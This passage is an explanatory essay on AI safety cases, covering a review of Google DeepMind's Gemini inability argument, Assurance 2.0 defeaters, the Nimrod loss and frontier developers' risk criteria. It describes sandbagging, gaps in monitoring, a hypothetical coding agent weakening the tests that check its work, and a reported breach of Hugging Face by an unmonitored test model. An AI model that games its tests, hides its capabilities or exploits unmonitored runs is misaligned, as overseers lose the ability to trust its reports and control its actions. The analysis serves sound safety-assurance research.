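Barrett and colleagues tested both premises in an external review dated April 2026. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. They judged the case by the standards for a release decision, which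 is harsh if it was only research. They also praised its clarity and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

### Severe harm without stealth

Google DeepMind's evidence for the first premise was thin. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. For the claim that harm requires situational awareness, Google DeepMind cited expert consensus and gave two sources, one of which also describes alignment failures that need no situational awareness.

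The reviewers' main counterexamples were the faulty software releases at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital. Because Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, the reviewers wrote their own definition, which sets the threshold at losses of $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. The CrowdStrike release meets that definition, since by one estimate it cost the British economy alone up to £2.3 billion. Knight Capital's loss was too small to meet it.

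Barrett and colleagues mention only briefly another incident that may be a better counterexample, because it was deliberate. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, built up enormous unauthorised positions and hid them behind fictitious trades. Google DeepMind could answer that Kerviel was unusually good at concealment because he had previously worked in the part of the bank that processed and checked trades. But then the premise depends on where "top human-level" stealth begins, which the case does not define.

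A model may also need less skill than the safety case assumes if the system around it makes up for some of what it lacks. A model that cannot work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions or in notes saved from earlier sessions. A series of steps that each look ordinary may escape notice even if the model is not especially good at hiding. In other pathways the reviewers describe, an employee gives the model far more access than the task needs, and the model causes harm without being able to work out where it is running or hide what it is doing.

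These pathways affect the logic of the case. If harm requires both capabilities, Google DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. If either can be enough for harm, it has to show that both are missing. The reviewers recommend changing the case to show this, though the change would not address pathways that need neither capability.

The reviewers also found that combinations of misuse and misalignment fell outside the categories in Google's safety framework, and they could not tell whether the Gemini case covered them. A misuse assessment typically covers a person who uses a model to do harm, and a misalignment assessment covers a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Neither necessarily covers a person who helps a misaligned model. Such a person could undermine the inability argument by giving the model something the argument relies on it lacking, such as knowledge of how the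 company monitors it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) shows how such a premise arises. Google identifies the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets each critical capability level at the minimum a model would need to follow them. It treats a model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk because the model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. But a capability needed on those paths may not be needed on one that nobody foresaw. An inability argument built on these thresholds therefore loses much of its advantage over a list of hazards.

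### What failed tests can prove

On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the capability than if it had it. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on the kinds of task Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that matters to the safety case, that the model lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause harm in real use.

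One reason is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests are variations on one problem, in which the model has to find and change a setting that is blocking its task. The reviewers counted only about three of the eleven as distinct. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided much evidence for Google DeepMind's claim.

A model can also fail a test because it stops too early or handles its tools badly, even though it understands its situation perfectly well. Such a failure is poor evidence of a lasting inability, because better software around the model could remove the obstacle. Most of the tests were of the model alone, whereas the reviewers' sketch of a realistic deployment has eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers.

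The most difficult possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This makes a test for deceptive ability partly circular, because a low score shows inability only if the model was not deceiving the testers. Google DeepMind listed this problem among the limitations of its case, but the reviewers found no measures against it. The training on successful examples that Clymer and colleagues recommend might help, since a model would have to resist the training to keep its ability hidden. In a pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) similarly claimed that its models had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but added that it lacked high confidence in its methods for bringing those capabilities out.

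The reviewers doubt that better tests would be enough. In their view, systems that can cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method can establish such a figure just by observing a system's behaviour from outside. Similarly, the nuclear industry requires knowledge of a reactor vessel's steel and manufacture as well as a good test record. Developers know much less about the inside of a large AI model.

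### A capability the developer is trying to add

Google DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. The reviewers objected that the company had not tied this period to anything measurable, such as a test score at which the case would expire. They were more concerned that the company would spend those months trying to make its models better at much of what the case said they could not do. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want. Nuclear operators, by contrast, try to prevent corrosion in their pipes after a leak-before-break approval.

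A safety margin can delay the problem. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for some further training. Once that margin runs out, the developer must write a new case. Google similarly sets alert thresholds intended to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. These measures work only if the developer can predict how fast the capability will grow.

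Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and later on arguments that a capable model will behave well. The Gemini case already mixed the first two. Google DeepMind called it an inability argument, but the level of stealth the company thought a model would need to cause the harm depended on human oversight, and the reviewers noted that this made it look like a control argument. If a team removes that oversight, a model with modest stealth might be able to cause the harm even though its abilities have not changed.

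Google DeepMind had an opportunity to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply. Its approach has changed since the 2025 case, however. In November 2025, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described Google's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The April 2026 framework, published ten days before the review and not in response to it, adds a formal threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the threshold when it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms" well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

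That is a lower bar than the stealth of the most skilled humans, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the stricter engineers would want. But Google can still use a model that crosses the threshold if it judges the remaining risk low enough, given the model's behaviour and the defences around it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore covers the model's capabilities and alignment, along with a broader assessment of loss-of-control risks and the key assumptions behind it. A developer that relies on good behaviour and safeguards in this way can no longer leave out every pathway that requires stealth, and has to assess how well the safeguards would work on each one.

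## The view that every omission must be recorded as a doubt

Assurance theorists allow a safety case to leave a factor unresolved if its author records the factor as a doubt, shows that the doubt is small enough to tolerate, and knowingly accepts it. They do not require proof that a hazard is impossible, and they set no general frequency below which a hazard stops mattering.

Assurance 2.0, the method that the external reviewers applied to Google DeepMind's Gemini case, has the most developed version of this rule. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that its authors have searched for objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection would change the decision. They don't have to remove every doubt, but they must find the doubts and show that the decision would stand despite them.

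An argument in Assurance 2.0 is a tree, with the main claim at the top and smaller claims supporting it. Every branch must end in evidence, a stated assumption, a separate sub-case or an accepted doubt. Each step must also be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one has to be true. If the smaller claims only make the larger one likely, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the reasoning is faulty or that a claim is missing.

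Anyone who divides a safety case's claim by hazard must add a side-claim that they have identified all the hazards and dealt with them "both individually and in combination". They can support this side-claim with evidence that they diligently used an accepted method of hazard analysis, or leave it as an open assumption. Either way, a reviewer can challenge the claim that the list of hazards is complete.

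Without such rules, leaving something out can make a case look stronger. One simple way to quantify confidence in an argument is to multiply the confidence in each of its parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a seven-part fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in every part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. Deleting one part raises the product to about 0.96.

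Bloomfield and Rushby point out this oddity themselves. They answer that deleting a part breaks the deductive step above it, unless the part was redundant, so the argument fails the logical check whatever its score. They no longer recommend the multiplication for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method that takes account of how an argument divides its claims.

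### What happens to a doubt

A defeater is a reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its support might fail. Somebody can attach a defeater to one point in the argument as a vague worry and make it more precise later. Once it is attached, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, up to the main one.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 paper, distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of a claim, while an undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt it. Omissions often produce undercutting defeaters. For example, a safety case might leave out the fact that a coding agent can edit the tests that check its work. This fact makes a passed test less reassuring, but it does not show that the agent will cause an outage.

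The people writing a safety case can settle a defeater in three ways. They can refute it with an argument and evidence that it is false. If it is true, they can change the system or the argument until it no longer applies, and keep a description of the original problem. Or they can accept it as a residual doubt. To do that, they have to consider how likely they are to be wrong about it and the worst that could then happen, and show that the resulting risk is below a threshold for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the choice of threshold to the people responsible for the system.

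They grade the risks from residual doubts as follows:

- **Significant:** a single doubt exceeds the threshold, so the authors must eliminate or mitigate it.
- **Minor:** a single doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it.
- **Manageable:** the authors have checked that a whole class of minor doubts stays below the threshold in number and combined severity.
- **Negligible:** the source of doubt is so trivial that even many doubts of that kind stay below the threshold together.

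A finished case may contain only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable as a class.

### An agent that can edit its own tests

Suppose a reviewer at the payments company notices that the coding agent can edit the automated tests. She attaches a defeater to the claim that the tests catch bad changes: "The agent can weaken a test, so a bad change may pass." The company's main claim about long outages loses its support until someone addresses the defeater.

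The company first tries to refute the defeater. An engineer skims three months of logs and finds no weakened tests. To judge what that is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several measures, including one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking:

weight of evidence = log [ P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false) ]

Here C is the claim that the agent does not weaken tests, and E is a search that finds nothing. If C is true, the search is sure to find nothing. But weakened tests are hard to spot, so suppose a quick search would also find nothing 60% of the time if C were false. The ratio is then only about 1.7, and its weight, the base-10 logarithm, is about 0.2. A better check is to run every edited test against a set of known faults. If that check would miss the problem only 5% of the time, a clean result would have a ratio of 20 and a weight of 1.3.

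The company runs the better check and finds four weakened tests. The defeater is true, so the company moves the payment service's own tests to a folder that the agent cannot change. A narrower doubt remains about the tests for a code library that the payment service shares with other products, because engineers still need the agent to update those tests.

The engineers judge from the logs that a weakened library test has at most a 1 in 20 chance over six months of letting through a change that stops the service. They think they would fail to undo such a change within an hour at most 1 time in 100. On these estimates, the chance of a long outage by this route is at most 1 in 2,000. The company tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of a long outage from all causes, and its threshold for a single doubt is 1 in 1,000, so this doubt looks minor.

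But the company has timed only one drill in which engineers undid a change, which is far too few to support the second figure. It would need about 300 successful drills in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts fail. It could automate them on a copy of the service, provided the copy behaves like the real one. Once it has done so, its record might look like this:

| Entry | What the company writes down |
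|---|---|
| Doubt | The agent can weaken tests for the shared library, so a bad change may pass |
| Claim in question | The automated tests catch bad changes |
| Findings and changes | Found four weakened tests in three months; moved the payment tests out of the agent's reach |
| Why the doubt remains | Engineers need the agent to update the library tests |
| Size | At most a 1 in 2,000 chance of a long outage in six months, based on 300 drills and a judgement from the logs |
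| Grade | Minor |
| Who accepts it | The head of payments engineering |

The last entry comes from general safety practice. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a documented risk or spend more on reducing it. Under British rules, the owner may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The company must therefore show that the doubt is small and explain why it did not simply take the library tests away from the agent.

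Ten doubts of this size add up to at most a 1 in 200 chance of a long outage, half of what the company tolerates. A hundred would add up to as much as 1 in 20, five times what it tolerates. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about code warnings that a person must judge because the software cannot, writing that "10 might be OK, but not 100". Records like this one provide the figures for adding up omissions, or for a joint test like the one for nuclear equipment.

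### Assumptions and gaps in knowledge

A stated assumption is a claim that the authors use without evidence and label as an assumption. An assurance deficit is a gap in the knowledge behind a claim. The payments company might assume that engineers read every change before they approve it. If nobody has measured how often engineers skim, that missing knowledge is an assurance deficit. A reviewer could attach the defeater "Engineers skim when the tests have passed" to the assumption.

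The difference matters because the remedies differ. The company can fill the deficit by timing reviews or planting more faults. If the results show that the assumption is wrong, the company would have to change the reviews or the argument.

Developers can also easily hide an awkward factor in an assumption. Assurance 2.0 allows a branch of the argument to end in an assumption, and the logical check does not test whether that assumption is true. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to give each assumption a probability, with a justification, when they calculate confidence. A reviewer looking for poorly supported omissions could sensibly start with the assumptions that lack this justification.

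### The hazards left open on the Nimrod

The loss of Nimrod XV230 shows what can happen when nobody follows up gaps in a safety case. Fuel that had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling caught fire on a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. British rules had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems did the first two phases of the Nimrod's case, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

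*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry's report, came out three years after the accident. According to Haddon-Cave's summary, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, because hazard H73, which destroyed the aircraft, was in both. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems had written only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not tell its customer how many there were. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

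Assurance 2.0 would probably have exposed the problem at that stage. An open hazard would have left the main claim visibly unsupported, however reassuring the presentation was. But the project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave found manifestly inadequate. That resembles accepting a residual doubt, and the logical check in Assurance 2.0 ignores accepted doubts. The method would then have helped only if a competent person had challenged the reasons for accepting the doubt.

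A single disaster is enough to show that the people who approve a safety case can overlook a hazard in its records, but not how often open hazards lead to accidents, since many aircraft may have flown safely with equally poor paperwork.

### Setting out to prove the case wrong

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases encourage this sort of confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they may give less attention to ways it could fail. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she questioned regulators' use of safety cases, partly because regulators may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be challenging it.

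In *NYTimes*, a 2014 email discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why confirmation bias, if it is such a problem, does not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs. His question has been somewhat less persuasive since the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, because the aircraft's design did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who reject some criticisms of safety cases, consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

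Assurance theorists reply that authors can counter the bias by deliberately looking for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of assurance. They also recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite of the main claim. Someone who has to argue seriously that the coding agent *will* cause a long outage is more likely to ask whether the agent can edit the tests.

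The reply is less convincing if the developer writes all the defeaters, because the developer can choose ones it already knows how to refute. For this reason, Barrett, Fox and colleagues want outsiders whose explicit task is to find flaws. The review of the Gemini case suggests that this can work, since the reviewers found counterexamples to one of the case's main premises. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that recording defeaters systematically is new and that its practical use needs further evaluation.

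### Too many doubts and too few readers

A search for doubts has no natural end, since every answer can raise another question. Bloomfield and Rushby would stop when the safety case's authors are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. That is a judgement, and people who want to finish may make it too early. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest prioritising defeaters by how much they could reduce confidence or damage the logic, how likely they are to be true, and how much effort they would take to resolve. This helps developers spend their time well, but they still have to decide when to stop.

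A more serious objection is that recording a doubt does not reduce it. Some practitioners measure progress by the share of defeaters they have resolved, such as 49 out of 50. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this score does not define how much confidence should rise with each defeater resolved. The payments company could resolve 49 trivial doubts and leave open the one about a failure that would stop the service.

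Under Assurance 2.0, developers avoid this mistake by assessing the risk of each accepted doubt, but the method cannot supply the evidence they need. The company could run 300 drills for the coding agent, but nobody knows of an equivalent for a doubt about whether a model is hiding its abilities. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect developers to find it very hard to reach 99.3% confidence in each part of an argument when the parts involve judgements about the future. An honest record would then show that the developer does not know how large the doubt is. That is useful to the person who has to decide, but to justify the omission the developer still needs a credible bound on the risk or a reason why the failure cannot happen.

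Long safety cases also go unread. Haddon-Cave complained that contractors padded military cases to give them a "thud factor", and said he had seen argument diagrams several yards long. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew its safety case existed. He recommended short "risk cases", written in-house with help from operators and maintainers. The problem persisted after his inquiry, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* warns that cases are all too often stores of evidence with no coherent thread.

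Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software can hide settled defeaters until someone wants to see them, and that evaluators should write a short "sentencing statement" explaining the decision. A summary makes the case easier to use, but its author can also leave things out. At the Nimrod handover meetings, the customer similarly relied on a presentation that concealed how much was unfinished. A sentencing statement should therefore at least give the number of accepted doubts, their combined risk and the largest of them.

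### Which hazards get onto the list

A developer can record doubts only about hazards that somebody has considered. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft has had an accident because software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not deal properly with the hazards. They also complain that the safety commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit do not explain how the hazards they cover were chosen.

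Feakins and colleagues made a similar criticism of AI safety cases in March 2026. They argue that it remains unclear which hazards such a case should identify and who should decide. Their example is goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards a goal that differs from what they want. Clymer and colleagues' framework concentrates on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a misspecified goal counts as a hazard only when it could do that much harm. If so, a model that flatters its users and worsens their psychological problems might be left out of the analysis, even if it affects many people.

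They recommend a hazard log, in which a developer lists each hazard and tracks the response to it. They think AI developers are well placed to keep one, because they already publish test results and descriptions of their models' risks. The log should also include harms that a safety measure creates. For instance, using human feedback to train a model not to help with weapons can also make the model more inclined to flatter. The risk owner would have to accept that side effect openly.

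A log of every possible harm from a general-purpose model could become as unreadable as the military safety cases that Haddon-Cave criticised. Under the assurance theorists' rule, the developer may study some harms in less depth than others, group minor harms, or set a severity threshold. But it must record what the threshold excludes and why, so that a reviewer can challenge the exclusion.

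## The view that a case should cover only severe, new and measurable risks

The leading AI developers use thresholds of this kind in their safety frameworks. They name a few kinds of severe harm, test new models for capabilities that could lead to them, and leave everything else to other policies. The choice of harms largely determines which risks get a safety case. Google, for example, writes a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, and it sets these levels only for the domains in its framework.

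Developers have good reasons to track only a few categories of harm. For each one, OpenAI has to work out how the harm could come about, build tests, run them before every major release and prepare safeguards. The work can include laboratory studies in biology. Safeguards are expensive too. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), new monitoring of its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A team that tried to do this for fifty harms would probably do it badly for most of them.

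If some harms must take priority, it makes sense to start with those that leave no chance to learn from a first accident. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, justifies special treatment for risks with a credible pathway to extreme, large-scale harm that could be immediate or irreversible.

A short list also lets a developer make stronger promises. In 2025 OpenAI committed to halting further development of a model that reached a critical capability level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It could hardly promise this for a harm it could not measure, because nobody would know when to stop. In August 2026 early evidence suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened security around the model and, partly for this reason,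 paused some of its training for two weeks, which it might not have done for a vaguely defined risk on a long list.

A developer can acknowledge the harms it leaves out of a safety case. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its safety framework, acknowledges that some catastrophic harms fail its criteria and "remain serious", and assigns them to other company processes. Meta can legitimately limit its claim this way as long as readers don't conclude that the model is safe in every respect. But failing a criterion is not always evidence that a risk is small.

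### Five criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI adopted its current criteria in April 2025, drawing partly on a list that Meta (2025) had published two months earlier. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk is:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
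3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or do economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once it was under way.

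Meta's four criteria omit measurability, but its version of plausibility requires a scenario that testers can simulate, which has much the same effect.

A risk must meet all five criteria to be listed, so each criterion can add to the number wrongly left out. If each criterion wrongly excluded one in ten of the risks that belong on the list, independently of the others, the five together would exclude about four in ten.

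A harm that fails the severity criterion is limited in size, provided the estimate is right, but the limit is very high. OpenAI uses a much lower limit in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The risks covered there include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 would probably meet the lower limit, but it falls far short of the severity criterion's hundreds of billions of dollars. A payments company worried about an hour-long outage could not use either limit to decide what its own safety case may omit.

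Smaller harms can also add up. A product that contributed to five deaths a week would contribute to more than 2,000 in eight years. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to come from one event, so these might count as severe. The risk could still fail the last criterion, because the developer could withdraw the product after the first few weeks.

A risk's failure to meet the plausibility criterion means more if people have looked hard for a pathway. In 2025 Meta's framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, because Meta wanted to concentrate on urgent outcomes instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. The second version added loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

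To do this, Meta had to change its method. It considered many of the eventual harms impossible to foresee, so instead of trying to list them, it looked for failures that many pathways to harm would have to pass through. It chose two: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Like an inability argument, this approach can cover pathways that nobody has described. It also shares that argument's weakness, because it would miss any pathway that needs neither failure.

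A harm that is not new can still be large. Human engineers already cause outages in payment services, so an outage caused by a coding agent is not new. But if the agent makes twenty times as many changes as the engineers did, with the same rate of serious faults, the company will have twenty times as many outages. OpenAI's wording allows for some of this, because an old harm at a new scale or cost can qualify. Whether a harm qualifies then depends largely on how the developer describes the outcome. Meta counts large-scale scams as a catastrophic outcome if AI makes them significantly cheaper or faster, and a developer could describe political propaganda in the same way.

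Whether a risk counts as new also depends on the baseline. In 2025 Meta compared an outcome with what people could do using "existing tools and resources". Under that wording, a risk could stop being new simply because capable AI models had become common. Meta's second version avoids this by excluding general-purpose AI from the baseline, and OpenAI's criterion excludes frontier AI.

Critics also object that a focus on new catastrophes diverts attention from harms that are already happening. In 2024 Heidy Khlaaf and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that concern about AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of current military uses of AI, such as surveillance and the selection of targets. Armies did both before they had AI, so a developer could easily decide that the resulting harms were not net new.

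The last criterion resembles the nuclear rule for slow hazards, but that rule applies only if staff will be able to respond. A harm can fail OpenAI's criterion because a remedy is feasible, even if nobody is assigned to notice the harm and apply the remedy. To justify leaving out a gradual harm, a safety case would need to specify who is watching for it and what they will do.

### Risks without a test

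Measurability is the hardest criterion to defend as a reason for leaving a risk out of a safety case, because it concerns what the developer knows how to do. A test is about as likely to be missing when the risk is large as when it is small, so its absence carries about zero weight of evidence, in Good and Turing's sense, about the size of the risk.

For some risks it may even be a bad sign. The better models become at sandbagging, the less their test results reveal.

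Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, left nuclear and autonomy risks out of its framework because it considered the methods for studying them immature. Immature methods are a reason to be less confident in any estimate of those risks, including an estimate that they are small.

Developers can reply that they don't forget a risk just because they can't yet measure it. OpenAI keeps five subjects as Research Categories, which are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet its criteria for tracking:

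- carrying out long tasks without human direction;
- sandbagging;
- surviving, spreading and acquiring resources independently;
- undermining safeguards;
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats.

OpenAI undertakes to study how each category could cause harm, develop better tests and share summaries where feasible. It also says that if a model might be sandbagging, it may use a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability. If a model has reached a high level in a tracked category and can also undermine safeguards, the argument for the safeguards must hold up despite the model's ability to undermine them. Meta likewise names outcomes that need more research before it can measure them rigorously.

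Listing a risk as a Research Category is much better than not mentioning it, and it resembles the assurance theorists' practice of recording a doubt. But the theorists also require the author to show that the doubt is small enough to accept. OpenAI can keep a risk in a Research Category without estimating its size, and the category has no threshold of its own that would stop a release.

Developers also treat uncertainty differently depending on whether they already track a risk. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Uncertainty about a tracked risk can therefore lead to stricter safeguards, whereas being unable to measure a risk is a reason not to track it.

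Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to this view in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though they speak only for themselves. Their main example is Anthropic's March 2025 framework. Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive AI but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. In the same framework, it committed to making a compelling case that it was not overlooking any way for a model to cause substantial risk.

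The two statements are hard to reconcile. Collman and colleagues argue that a well-supported claim that the risk of catastrophe from extreme persuasion is below some percentage would justify leaving extreme persuasion out of a safety case, but that saying "We don't understand super-persuasion" does not. They want developers to estimate the risk from every source, including sources nobody has identified, and to publish the total.

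Collman and colleagues accept that any such number would be a guess, but they still want developers to give one and state its uncertainty. The uncertainty could be very wide, since there is even less evidence about extreme persuasion than about the payments company's agent. A board could not use a range from one in a million to one in ten to decide whether to release a model, but the developer could no longer claim that the omitted risk is insubstantial. The developer could still release the model under a narrower claim.

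### Opposite decisions about manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, included persuasion as a tracked risk. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that many of the problems involved need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It did not specify which criteria. The company said it would rely on its rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse.

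In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to OpenAI's decision. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that it ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the change. He thought manipulation was less clearly defined and harder to test before release than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, so terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it.

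OpenAI could have taken a middle option by keeping persuasion as a Research Category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the company for not doing even that. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from dealing with the risk.

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company was concerned about misuse of models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind told Axios that it had built new tests for this.

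Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group does not use AI, another talks to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and the third talks to a model without explicit steering. The researchers then measure the participants' attitudes again, observe what they do, and explain the experiment to them. They assess both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

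So a risk that one researcher considered too difficult to test before release was at least partly testable within a year. The experiment doesn't show that the risk is large, or that a model that can change one person's mind in a study could change the result of an election. But tests for biological weapons are similarly indirect. OpenAI measures whether a model can help with steps such as obtaining materials or fixing a laboratory procedure, and has to infer from this how much it would help someone cause an epidemic. If such indirect tests are good enough for weapons, developers need some other reason to leave manipulation out of a safety case.

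OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes harmful manipulation among the risks it covers, but describes the approach as exploratory and sets no capability tiers for it. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than testing the model beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and may leave traces that a single conversation does not. A safety case could cite this to justify omitting pre-release tests if it showed how many campaigns the monitoring detects, and how early. A developer that lets people download its model could not rely on the same argument, because it cannot monitor what they do with their own copies.

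OpenAI moved nuclear weapons from its tracked categories to its Research Categories and gave two kinds of reason. The first is that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise. These obstacles are evidence that a model adds little to the risk. The second is that nobody can study the subject fully without access to classified information, which explains why OpenAI lacks a good test but doesn't reduce the risk.

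The three developers' frameworks now differ on several major risks:

| Framework | Manipulation | Nuclear weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Not included | Research Category | Tracks self-improvement; studies other forms of autonomy |
| Google's version 3.1, April 2026 | Included | Included | Included |
| Meta's version 2 | Not included | Not included | Included |

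Some of the differences may reflect different products. Others look like different judgements about the same evidence, or differences in how willing the companies are to start before the methods are ready. Google chose its domains because early research suggested that significant or severe risks were most likely to arise there, but its explanation doesn't list the domains it rejected. Readers therefore can't check Google's omissions as they can check OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion.

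A safety case that omits a harm because another policy covers it also needs evidence about that policy. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, about one of its language models, provides some by discussing content safety and the model's general behaviour alongside the catastrophic risks in Meta's framework. A safety case could cite such evidence for each excluded harm and name the person responsible. Otherwise, each team may assume that another team is handling the harm.

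### A breach outside the monitored runs

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, mainly the internal use of its most advanced models and the largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that escaped was not being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

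The breach shows a weakness in the argument from scarce attention. Concentrating on the greatest dangers works only if the developer has ranked the dangers correctly, and it then collects less information about those it ranked low. The breach doesn't show that a longer list of harms would have helped, because cybersecurity was already one of OpenAI's tracked categories. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and rewarding success. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

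Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to combine its safeguards across training and release. OpenAI's announcement concerns monitoring, alignment and security, and doesn't mention the five criteria or persuasion. On 1 September OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so.

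### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

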